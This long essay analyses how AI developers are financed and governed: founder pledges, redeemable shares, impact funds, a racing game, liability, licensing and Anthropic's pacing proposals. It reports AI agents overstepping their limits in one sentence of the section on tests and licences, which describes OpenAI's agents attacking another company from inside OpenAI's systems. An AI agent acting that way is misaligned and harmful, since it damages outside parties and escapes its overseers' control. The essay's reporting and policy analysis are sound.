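OpenAI's founders used their fear of Google to argue for a nonprofit in 2015, a for-profit subsidiary in 2017 and an alliance with Tesla in 2018. The danger they described stayed much the same, but each new plan to prevent it needed more money. Perhaps they were just learning how expensive AI research is. But a fear that can justify raising nearly any amount of money does little to help founders decide when to stop.

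### The argument for staying at the frontier

Altman's email contains an early form of an argument that careful AI companies still use. The argument is that somebody will build advanced AI, so it is better if careful people are among those who do. On this view, to study the most dangerous models, set industry standards and get governments to listen, a company must build models about as capable as its rivals'. That is expensive, so it must raise money and sell products. Anthropic relies on this argument when it says commercial success helps its safety research.

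A company with a safety mission has good reasons to build leading models. Researchers can't test a dangerous ability in a model they don't have. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms also attracted attention because the military was already using its models. Few people would have noticed a minor company's refusal.

Starting a careful AI company also adds a competitor. OpenAI was founded partly to counter Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after leaving OpenAI. Anyone who believes a careful company should build AI, but distrusts the existing ones, has a reason to start another, and each new company gives all of them more reason to hurry.

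Whether a careful company reduces risk by joining the AI race depends on how much it improves its rivals' behaviour compared with how much it speeds them up. Suppose its research and example would lower the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, while the extra competition would raise it by three. Joining would then do harm, even if the company was the most careful in the race. If competition raised the risk by only one point, joining would help. Nobody can measure these effects well, and founders who own shares have a financial reason to prefer the estimate that favours joining.

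Neither a founder's financial motive nor their sincere belief settles whether the argument is right. It helps to ask what the founder would do if the argument stopped supporting growth, because the answer can separate conviction from rationalization. Founders could answer in advance by saying how close to the frontier they need to be. If being within six months of the best model is enough for influence, a company that is ahead can slow down and keep its influence. If its founders always find a reason to stay in front, they want more than the argument justifies.

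Founders could also say what would change their minds. For example, they might agree to reconsider if no competitor had copied their main safeguards after two years. Accepting the same argument from a rival who claimed to be more careful would also be a good sign.

The record so far is mixed. OpenAI's promise to help a safety-minded rival that gets close to AGI first is unusual for an ambitious company. But OpenAI doesn't have to act on it until such a rival exists, and it would have a large say in deciding whether one did. As competition grew, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its more recent decision to delay training its next model is some evidence of conviction, though limited because the delay is short.

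### Giving founders voting control

Founders with enough votes, like Anthropic's, don't have to fear that investors will dismiss them, but the other influences on their choices largely remain. Investors still chose which founders to fund, most of the founders' wealth still depends on the share price, and rivals are just as much of a threat.

The two theories of risk-taking disagree about whether security makes founders more careful. Banerjee and Szydlowski's model gives some reason to think it does, but Broughman and Wansley's examples suggest otherwise. WeWork's board tolerated Neumann's self-dealing, and investors in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX didn't take board seats while the company stole billions of dollars from its customers. Start-up investors have also accepted founder control more often in recent years. They evidently don't expect it to make founders much less ambitious, though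 competition between investors has made it harder for them to refuse.

Wasserman's results suggest that keeping control leaves founders with a less valuable company. However, the typical company in that study had raised only $7 million. Anthropic's founders got both extra votes and a record stock market listing, so the most sought-after founders don't face this trade-off.

### Giving the money away

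Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. The company has also committed about 5 percent of its stock to public benefit. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, with each founder's shares worth roughly $21 billion, the founders' gifts would total about $118 billion and the company's about $75 billion.

The table shows how much one founder would personally gain if the shares rose by 10 percent, with and without the pledge. The last row shows a stricter promise for comparison.

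| Promise | Kept before the rise | Kept after the rise | Personal gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $21 billion | $23.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Give away 80 percent | $4.2 billion | $4.62 billion | $420 million |
| Keep $1 billion and give away the rest | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |

Most people would find $420 million a powerful incentive, but someone who already has $4.2 billion may not care much about it. A founder's promise to keep only a fixed sum would work like a self-imposed profit cap. Any such pledge depends on the founders keeping their word, unless they have already transferred the shares permanently.

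The company's commitment ensures that the public gets some of the money if Anthropic succeeds, whatever the seven founders later decide to do with their own fortunes. It doesn't change what any founder keeps.

Both commitments also give founders an unselfish reason to want a higher share price. If delaying a model lowered Anthropic's value by 5 percent, each founder would personally lose about $210 million, but charities would eventually get about $9.6 billion less. A founder who would be ashamed to release a risky model for personal gain might still release it to help the people those charities could reach.

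A founder's pledge to donate wealth is poor evidence of caution, and it may even make the founder more willing to gamble. In Broughman and Wansley's example, the founder dislikes risk because a second fortune would add less to a comfortable life than the first. But for someone who plans to give the money away, a second billion dollars can pay for nearly as many vaccines as the first. That founder might value the risky shares at their average payoff of $30 million instead of $12.75 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had pledged to give away most of his wealth, though one case can't show that generosity encourages recklessness. A founder who cares about the public should also count the harm from a disaster, as well as the good the donations would do.

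Founders also want more than money. Wasserman cites research showing that self-employed people earn less on average than employees, possibly because they enjoy being their own boss. In his notes, Brockman mentions losing choice as well as money. In the lawsuit, Musk asked the court to give any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit and to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. He was willing to give up the money, but he still wanted to decide who would lead a competitor to his own company.

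Large gifts also give founders power. A founder with about $17 billion to donate can decide which causes grow, and organizations that hope for a grant have a reason to avoid criticizing the donor's company. This matters most for groups that study AI safety or propose rules for AI companies. Founders may also keep the votes of shares they give away. Dario Amodei, for example, can vote some shares that belong to charities. Founders who wanted to give up this influence could let independent people choose the recipients and vote the shares. If those people sold the shares early, later changes in Anthropic's share price wouldn't affect how much the charities received.

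## Other ways to finance a company with a mission

A founder's promise to give money away doesn't change what the company's investors need from it. Some reformers therefore want a different kind of investor. Eric Ries told Thought Economics that founders increasingly avoid outside money altogether because they see it as a form of corruption. Their companies then grow more slowly, and investors who would have treated them well never get to invest.

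The table compares the main alternatives with an ordinary venture fund. Individual deals vary a good deal.

| Kind of finance | Who supplies the money | What they can earn | How they get it back | Usual control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary venture fund | Pension funds, endowments, foundations | No limit | Sale or listing, within about ten years | Board seats and vetoes |
| Fund without an end date | Similar institutions and wealthy families | No limit | Dividends, or selling their part of the fund | Board seats and vetoes |
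| Redeemable shares | Investors who support steward-ownership | A fixed multiple | The company buys the shares back | Few or no votes |
| Impact fund | Wealthy individuals, foundations, development banks | Usually no limit | Mostly a sale, sometimes a buyback | Board seats, plus some duties on social goals |
| AI safety venture fund | People worried about AI | No limit | Sale or listing | Little, because the stakes are small |
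| Philanthropic investment | Foundations and donors | Anything from nothing to a market return | Repayment, a sale, or never | Whatever the parties agree |
| Public money | Taxpayers | Often nothing directly | Often never | Conditions in grants and contracts |

### A company that buys out its investors

In steward-ownership, people committed to a company's purpose keep control of it and can't sell that control for private gain. Outsiders can invest by buying shares with few or no votes, which the company later buys back at an agreed price.

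Suppose a company that tests other firms' AI models needs $5 million. It sells nonvoting shares and must buy them back for $15 million, three times what investors paid. It uses half its profits each year to do so, and pays nothing in years without profits. If it makes $4 million in profit a year from the fourth year on, it pays investors $2 million a year and finishes the buyback in the eleventh year. The investors earn about 17 percent a year, comparable to the return of a good venture fund.

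Under ordinary venture terms, the founder might sell 20 percent of the company for the same $5 million. The table shows what the founder would end up with, ignoring later investors and the timing of payments.

| Total that all the owners take out of the company | Founder's part under venture terms | Founder's part with redeemable shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30 million | $24 million | $15 million |
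| $75 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $1 billion | $800 million | $985 million |

Redeemable shares therefore cost a founder a lot if the company is a modest success and little if it becomes enormous. Few companies become enormous, so a founder would choose these shares mainly to keep control.

Holders of redeemable shares have less control over a company than venture investors do. If the company finds a flaw in its product and delays the launch by a year, venture investors with a board seat can argue against the delay, and the company may have more trouble raising its next round. Holders of redeemable shares get each payment a year later, which lowers their return from about 17 to 15 percent, but they can't replace the founder. Once the company has paid them, it has no investors left who could ask for a sale.

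However, the founder can still sell the company right after the buyback. To prevent that, steward-ownership needs a separate safeguard, such as a share that lets an independent foundation veto any sale. The buyback payments also take half the company's profits for more than seven years, while a rival with venture money can reinvest all of its profits. A founder can avoid paying by spending the profits on research or salaries, so investors without votes need a contract that defines profit carefully.

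Failures are a bigger problem for the investors. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty such companies. If ten fail and the other ten pay in full, the fund turns $100 million into $150 million, or about 6 percent a year before fees. Because returns are capped, no large success can make up for the failures, so the fund needs companies that seldom fail, such as a testing firm that already has paying customers rather than a research company that may never have any.

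### Why Indie.vc closed

The American venture firm O'Reilly AlphaTech Ventures tried something similar in 2015. Its Indie.vc programme backed businesses that aimed to make a profit early and didn't want to grow as fast as possible, and it let founders buy back its stake, as Axios' *Venture capital platform Indie.vc is shutting down* (2021) reports. The programme funded nearly 40 companies.

The Hustle's *Indie.vc shut down, but its vision for venture capital lives on* reports that the companies Indie.vc funded increased their revenue by an average of 100 percent in twelve months and 300 percent in twenty-four. But Indie.vc had been only part of an $85 million fund, and when the firm planned a new fund devoted entirely to the model, 80 percent of its investors dropped out. The programme's founder, Bryce Roberts, closed it in March 2021 and wrote that he had not found "that same level of enthusiasm"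 among institutions, according to ImpactAlpha's *Indie.vc prioritized ‘revenues over rounds.’ Investors balked*.

Roberts still expected the companies to return more than five times the money invested within four or five years (Silicon Florist's *And so it goes* (2021)). If he was right, the investors turned down a good fund. But he was forecasting the success of an idea he was selling, and the investors had no finished fund to check his forecast against. The closure is good evidence that institutions hesitate to fund slower growth, but only weak evidence about whether it gives investors good returns.

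In Indie.vc's *Why Indie exists*, Roberts again invites founders to get in touch, and hopes to back the first business to earn $100 million in revenue with fewer than ten employees. If AI makes such companies common, more founders may need only one small investment. Buyback terms would suit their companies much better than companies that must keep raising money.

### More time

An evergreen fund has no end date, so it doesn't have to sell its shares after ten years. Sequoia Capital, a well-known American venture firm, moved to an open-ended main fund in 2021. Such a fund could hold shares in a company that takes twenty-five years to succeed, or keep them through a long delay for safety reasons.

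Its investors still need some way to get their money out. If they can withdraw at set times, the managers must keep enough cash or listed shares to pay them, and must put a price on companies whose shares aren't being traded. Managers whose pay depends on those prices have a reason to set them high. Having more time also doesn't make anyone care about the mission, since a patient investor may be willing to wait twenty years for a company to dominate its market.

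Ries has also tried to make public shareholders more patient. He founded the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which asks companies to commit to long-term thinking and to a wider group than their shareholders. It sets broad principles rather than detailed rules (Governance Intelligence, *Long-Term Stock Exchange has first listings*, 2021). The software companies Asana and Twilio were the first to join, in August 2021, and both kept their listings on the New York Stock Exchange (Fortune, *Silicon Valley's Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies*, 2021).

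The clothing reseller ThredUp followed in 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Long-Term Stock Exchange*. In December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange featured only Asana, ThredUp and the Latin American trade bank Bladex on its website, not Twilio.

The exchange has had only four known listings in more than five years. Double listings also limit what it can do, because anyone can still buy Asana's shares in New York and sell them the same day. A company's promises to the exchange may influence its managers, but they don't change who owns the company. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, even though Ries had helped it with its governance.

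### What impact investors give up

Impact funds aim for a social or environmental benefit as well as a profit. If their investors accept lower returns, the companies these funds back should have more room to put a mission first. In *Impact investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) tested whether investors accept lower returns, using about 24,000 investments that some 3,500 investors made in venture and growth funds between 1995 and 2014. Of the 4,659 funds, 159 stated both aims.

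The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than comparable funds. If an ordinary fund earned 15 percent a year, $100 million would grow to $266 million in seven years, compared with $199 million in the impact fund.

Investors may have hoped for higher returns than they got, so low returns alone don't show that they accepted them willingly. Barber and colleagues therefore estimated each fund's expected return from what investors knew when it was raising money, and examined which funds investors chose. Investors behaved as if they would give up 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points of return a year to be in an impact fund. In the example, that accounts for $38 million to $54 million of the $67 million gap, and the rest may be returns that investors hoped for but didn't get.

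Investors differed widely in how much return they would give up. Development organizations and foundations would give up 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Public pension funds, banks and insurers also accepted lower returns, perhaps partly because of political pressure. Investors that face legal limits on pursuing nonfinancial aims, such as US private pension funds, gave up less. A good deal of money is therefore available from investors willing to accept lower returns, but the law keeps some of it from companies with a mission.

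The discount also depended on the cause. Investors accepted lower returns for funds working on poverty or the environment, but not reliably for those investing in health, education or infrastructure. Barber and colleagues suggest that people give up more in returns for something they regard as a public good than for something that could be a profitable business. They call this result preliminary. If it's right, investors might stop accepting lower returns from an AI safety company as soon as it looked like a good investment.

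### What impact funds put in their contracts

A fund's investors may care about a mission, but its managers run the fund. *Contracts with (Social) benefits* (Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, 2021) examines the contracts of 53 impact funds and 96 of their agreements with companies.

| Term | How many had it |
| --- | --- |
| Fund measures its social impact | 72 percent of funds |
| Fund has a committee on impact | 17 percent of funds |
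| Managers' pay depends on impact | 9 percent of funds |
| Fund can veto departures from the company's business plan | 43 percent of company contracts |
| Pay at the company depends on impact | 2 percent of company contracts |
| Company's mission stays locked in after the fund sells | 3 percent of company contracts |

Nearly all the managers thus earned more when profit rose, but nothing extra for doing good. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, that should pull their attention away from the mission. Geczy and colleagues offer some reasons why it might not. A clean energy company can help the climate only if it sells energy, so profit and benefit rise together. Most funds also gave their investors an advisory role in overseeing the fund, and used board seats to monitor the companies. Geczy and colleagues still find it puzzling that so few funds loosened the link between pay and profit.

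The rarity of lasting protection matters more for AI. Even while an impact fund owns shares, it has limited control over a company's mission, and in 97 percent of the contracts nothing bound the next owner. Funds usually sell their shares fairly soon. Among the 38 funds whose planned life Geczy and colleagues could establish, the median was ten years, and none lasted longer than fourteen even with extensions. The funds volunteered their contracts, so funds with weaker terms may have chosen not to take part.

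Before investing, an impact fund could require a company to adopt a guardian with a permanent veto. The guardian would keep its veto after the fund sold its shares, so the fund could sell to anyone. The fund would probably get a lower price for the shares, but its investors have shown that they will accept lower returns.

### Funds for AI safety companies

A few venture investors now specialize in AI safety. For example, Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, announced the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025, with first investments of about $100,000 each. That amount can pay for a small team to build a tool that monitors AI agents or checks a model for hidden flaws. The founders get an investor who understands why the work matters and won't press them to drop it for something easier to sell.

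Most such funds buy ordinary venture shares, so they still need a few very large successes. This need leads them to favour products many companies will buy. Research that helps everyone but earns nothing will still need grants. A safety company may also depend on the AI developers it is supposed to check. If three developers supply most of its revenue, a harsh report on one of them could cost it a third of its income, whoever owns its shares.

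Founders could reduce the pressure on any single company by pooling some of their shares. If a hundred safety companies each put 2 percent into a common fund and one grew to be worth $10 billion, the fund would receive $200 million, or $2 million for each company. A founder whose research was useful but unprofitable would benefit from another company's success. But the most promising founders would have the least reason to join, so the investor would have to make pooling a condition of funding from the start.

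### Donors and governments

A foundation can buy shares or make a loan instead of giving a grant, and can use any money it gets back to fund the next company. It can accept a low return or none, which makes it the natural investor for safety work with few customers. Since it has nobody to repay, it can also attach permanent conditions.

Donors may soon have much more to give. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. Little of it will come immediately, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. It will also go to many causes, including global health and animal welfare. If even 1 percent went to safety companies, they would receive $370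 million a year, enough for 74 investments of $5 million. But they would then depend on the financial success of the industry they are meant to check, and a fall in AI share prices would reduce their funding just as developers were cutting costs.

Governments can fund a company by giving it research grants, contracts or cheap computing, or by buying shares. Public money suits work that benefits everyone, such as testing methods that any developer can use, and a grant takes no votes from the founder. But governments have their own aims, and when the US Department of Defense disagreed with Anthropic about the use of its models, it had far more ways to press the company than any investor did. A government that also owned shares would profit from the growth of a company it regulates.

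### Paying for a frontier developer

Most of these sources are far too small for a company that builds the most advanced models. Geczy and colleagues cite an industry survey's estimates of about $33 billion for global impact investing in 2019 and $82 million for the median fund. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was almost four times the 2019 total. Donors giving Ransohoff's $37 billion a year would need more than three years to match that round, even if they spent the money on nothing else.

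Redeemable shares fail at this scale because buying them back would take too much of the company's profit for too long. Suppose Anthropic had sold its $65 billion of shares in May 2026 with a duty to buy them back at three times the price. It would owe $195 billion. If it made $20 billion a year in profit and spent half of that on the buyback, it would need almost twenty years, and each year it would have $10 billion less for computing capacity than a rival with the same profit.

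Few of Anthropic's May investors could count on more than tripling their money, so many might have accepted a cap on returns at that level for a small discount on the share price, provided that they could sell their shares on the stock market instead of waiting for the company to buy them back. A large developer could therefore list shares with capped returns. However, its founders would have to want this, and investors could put their money into a rival without a cap.

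Governments are the only source on the list that could pay for a frontier developer without expecting a financial return. OpenAI's $122 billion is less than 2 percent of annual US federal spending. But a government that paid for the most powerful AI would expect a large say in its use, and whether that protected a mission to benefit all of humanity would depend on the government.

### Anthropic's first backers

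Anthropic's history shows how much influence mission-minded investors keep once a company raises larger sums. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded AI safety work for years, led its first round of $124 million in May 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Months later, Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million for about 13.6 percent of the company, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026). All three had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good.

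An investor's intentions don't bind whoever owns the shares next. Bankman-Fried's stake passed to people who didn't share his aims. After his company FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy administrators sold the shares for about $1.34 billion to raise money for creditors. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the buyers included Jane Street, the trading firm where he had once worked.

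He would have lost most of his influence even without the bankruptcy, because Anthropic issued so many new shares after he invested. Huxiu estimates that the stake would have been worth more than $30 billion at the listing. That is only about 2 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion in all (Mowshowitz), more than a thousand times what Tallinn's round brought in.

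Moskovitz was a non-voting board observer. He had earlier given money to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business. In November, *The New York Times* reported that he was worried about Anthropic too, because AI was advancing too quickly for society to control. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes his statement that he and his wife, Cari, invested "to promote safety". He was about to make billions of dollars from the company, and he was expressing his concern on social media. His public complaint suggests that any private influence he had wasn't enough.

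The early backers' most lasting contribution may be that they agreed, before investing, to the planned trust, which every later investor had to accept or negotiate away. The founders were so sought after that ordinary venture funds might have agreed to it too, but investors who cared about safety had no reason to resist and could have asked for more. In 2021, when Anthropic was a small laboratory without a product, they would have given up very little by granting the trust a permanent right to halt a dangerous release. Moskovitz later became worried enough to want such a right, but by then he could no longer insist on it.

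## Rules and incentives that apply to every AI company

If Anthropic's first backers had secured a permanent right to halt dangerous releases, the right would have covered only Anthropic's models. How much such a right protects the public depends partly on what rivals do when one company slows down.

The problem can be illustrated with a simple game in which two AI companies each choose to develop their models carefully or quickly. The numbers are profits in arbitrary units and exclude any harm to the public.

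| | Company B is careful | Company B is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company A is careful | Both earn 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| Company A is fast | A earns 4, B earns 1 | Both earn 2 |

Each company earns more by being fast, whatever the other does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival is fast. So both go fast and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both were careful.

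Suppose company A has a mission guardian who insists on care. B would still earn 4 by being fast and only 3 by being careful, so it stays fast, and A earns only 1. The guardian may have done some good, since one reckless company is probably less dangerous than two. But B is no slower than before, and A has less money for research and staff.

Now suppose the government charges any fast company 1.5. Against a careful rival, a fast company keeps 2.5, which is less than the 3 it could earn by being careful. Against a fast rival, it keeps 0.5, which is less than the 1 it could earn by being careful. Both companies now do best by being careful, so both earn 3 and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 1 would work, but only if both companies face it. If only A faced it, A would be careful and B would be fast, just as with the guardian.

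The game assumes that caution costs money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks one company's example can change that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If caution attracted enough good researchers, it could pay for itself without any law. This is Amodei's own account, though, and the approach probably works best for practices that cost little to copy. Competition has also led several companies to weaken their promises to pause.

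### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a race lowers safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

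A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The mathematics is simplest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds a risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If this value is 1 or more, they take every precaution.

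The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set to 2. At this value, the largest possible difference in skill counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
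| Two teams, e = 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

As expected, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in this model. Information can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. If every team's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity lowers it to 40 percent.

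There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if all skills are public than if each team knows only its own. More teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team seldom beats many others. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

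The model has one race and one winner, and each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas real companies release AI systems every few months and can learn from accidents. The result about information still matters for policy because many proposals would require companies to publish how capable their systems are. In the model, disclosure alone usually makes the race more dangerous. But governments and rivals need this information to check that a company is keeping to a limit, so disclosure is safest when combined with a limit.

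### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it can work like the charge in the game. Suppose going fast creates a 5 percent chance of an accident that does 30 units of damage. The company then expects to pay 1.5, which is enough to make it careful. But if it can pay only 10 before going bankrupt, it expects to pay only 0.5, and going fast is profitable again.

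Compulsory insurance would help with this. An insurer that had to cover the full 30 would charge a fast company at least 1.5 in advance. It would also have a reason to inspect the company and charge it less for taking better precautions. The United States already requires owners of nuclear power plants to buy insurance, and to share the cost if a large accident happens at another owner's plant. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety.

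The worst AI accidents may be too large to insure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." Liability and insurance therefore suit serious but limited accidents, and do little about a disaster that would destroy the company, its insurer and the courts.

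People harmed by AI in the United States can already sue under ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. In the European Union, a directive that countries must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. Neither the United States nor the EU requires AI developers to insure against catastrophes.

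Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that companies should be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. But a court deciding what care is reasonable may look at what other companies do, so if they are all moving fast, a company that does the same can look reasonable. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, would avoid this problem but cost developers more.

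### Tests and licences

A mandatory test bans companies from releasing a model before it passes, rather than making early release more expensive, so none can gain customers by skipping the test. A licence goes further, because the company needs the government's permission to act and can lose it. Both require regulators to know which tests matter, and a rule that covers only public releases would not cover accidents like OpenAI's in July, when its agents attacked another company from inside OpenAI's systems.

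Some of this is already law, but mostly in the form of disclosure and testing by the companies themselves:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.
- New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.
- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

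None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a model, and Congress hasn't passed one that does.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the rule. California's law, as enacted, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue, or about $1.3 billion for a company earning at Anthropic's rate. In the game, a charge of less than 1 changes nothing, and California's maximum is probably far below what a company could gain by releasing a leading model a month early.

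### Agreements between companies

Even without a law, two companies could agree to be careful and earn 3 each. But each could then gain by secretly going fast, so they would need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating.

OpenAI has proposed the beginnings of such an agreement. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (OpenAI, 30 November 2026), calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check.

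As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Jakub Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and lower scores are better. The measure is attractive because several companies can calculate it on the same text. But later training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its text prediction much, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build something more dangerous.

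Competition law is another obstacle. US courts are very suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and companies that lose such a case pay triple damages. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price, rejecting its defence that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts might also reject a safety defence from AI companies that agreed to delay their models. An agreement to share test methods would carry much less legal risk, because it needn't limit anyone's output.

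Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together for a rule, even one that would restrict competition. AI companies that want to slow down together therefore take less legal risk by asking Congress to require it than by agreeing to it among themselves.

### Sharing exceptional profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies would promise in advance to give away a large part of any profits so great that only a transformative technology could produce them. For example, a company might promise half of its profits above 1 percent of the world's yearly output (roughly $1.2 trillion). If it made $2 trillion in profit, it would give away $400 billion. The promise costs almost nothing when the company makes it, so a board might agree to it. No law requires such a clause. OpenAI's old profit cap protected the public's share in a similar way until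 OpenAI removed it.

A windfall clause changes the game less than a charge on being fast does. If the clause took everything a company earned above 3, a fast company would gain nothing by beating a careful one, so two careful companies could stay careful. But if both were already fast, neither would want to slow down first, because it would still earn 1 instead of 2.

Sharing profits with the rival would work better. If the two companies split all their profits equally, each would earn 2.5 when one was careful and the other fast. Being careful would then be each company's best choice whatever the other did. In the game, this works as long as each company receives more than a third of the other's profits. Competition authorities would probably object if the two leading developers shared profits this way. A windfall clause could still make a race somewhat safer if the money also reached rivals'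 staff and countries, because they would have less to lose by coming second, which is equivalent to lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Slowing down alone

*Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in advanced AI development in June 2026. According to a summary from Fudan University, the company's reason for not pausing alone is that it would fall behind without achieving its broader safety aims. A company in the first game would reason the same way.

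On 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus in October that the company would do little to slow down on its own. It would let independent evaluators work inside the company, but the other measures had to apply across the industry. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company that tells investors this has a strong financial reason to speed up AI-driven AI development, the process that worries its leaders most.

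Anthropic then went a little further than he expected. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. OpenAI said that it too had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at some competitive disadvantage.

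Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much such measures would achieve. Its model predicts that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so when the run starts, the company can use whatever it has learned in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The waiting periods do more, if companies keep them up:

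| Wait before a new model may help to build the next | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even so, the estimate suggests that Anthropic's training delay does very little to slow AI progress, though it shows that the company's leaders will give up some commercial advantage.

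### What Amodei proposes

Amodei's essay sets out five principles for a federal law on the most advanced models:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or testers it licenses, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
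- A new model with much greater capabilities could not help to develop future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- The pace of development would depend on safety, and the government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk.

The waiting period is the proposal most like the charge in the game, because it removes part of what a company gains by being first. The evaluators matter because a company racing its rivals has a reason to hide how fast it is going.

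Lifland supports most of these ideas but thinks they are far from enough. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does support talks with China and limits on its access to advanced chips.

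They disagree about how long safety research needs and whether China would keep a deal. An American law would slow only American companies, like a charge in the game that only one company pays. The law makes sense if those companies are far enough ahead to slow down and still lead. If Lifland is right about how many years the research needs, their lead is too short.

### The charge of regulatory capture

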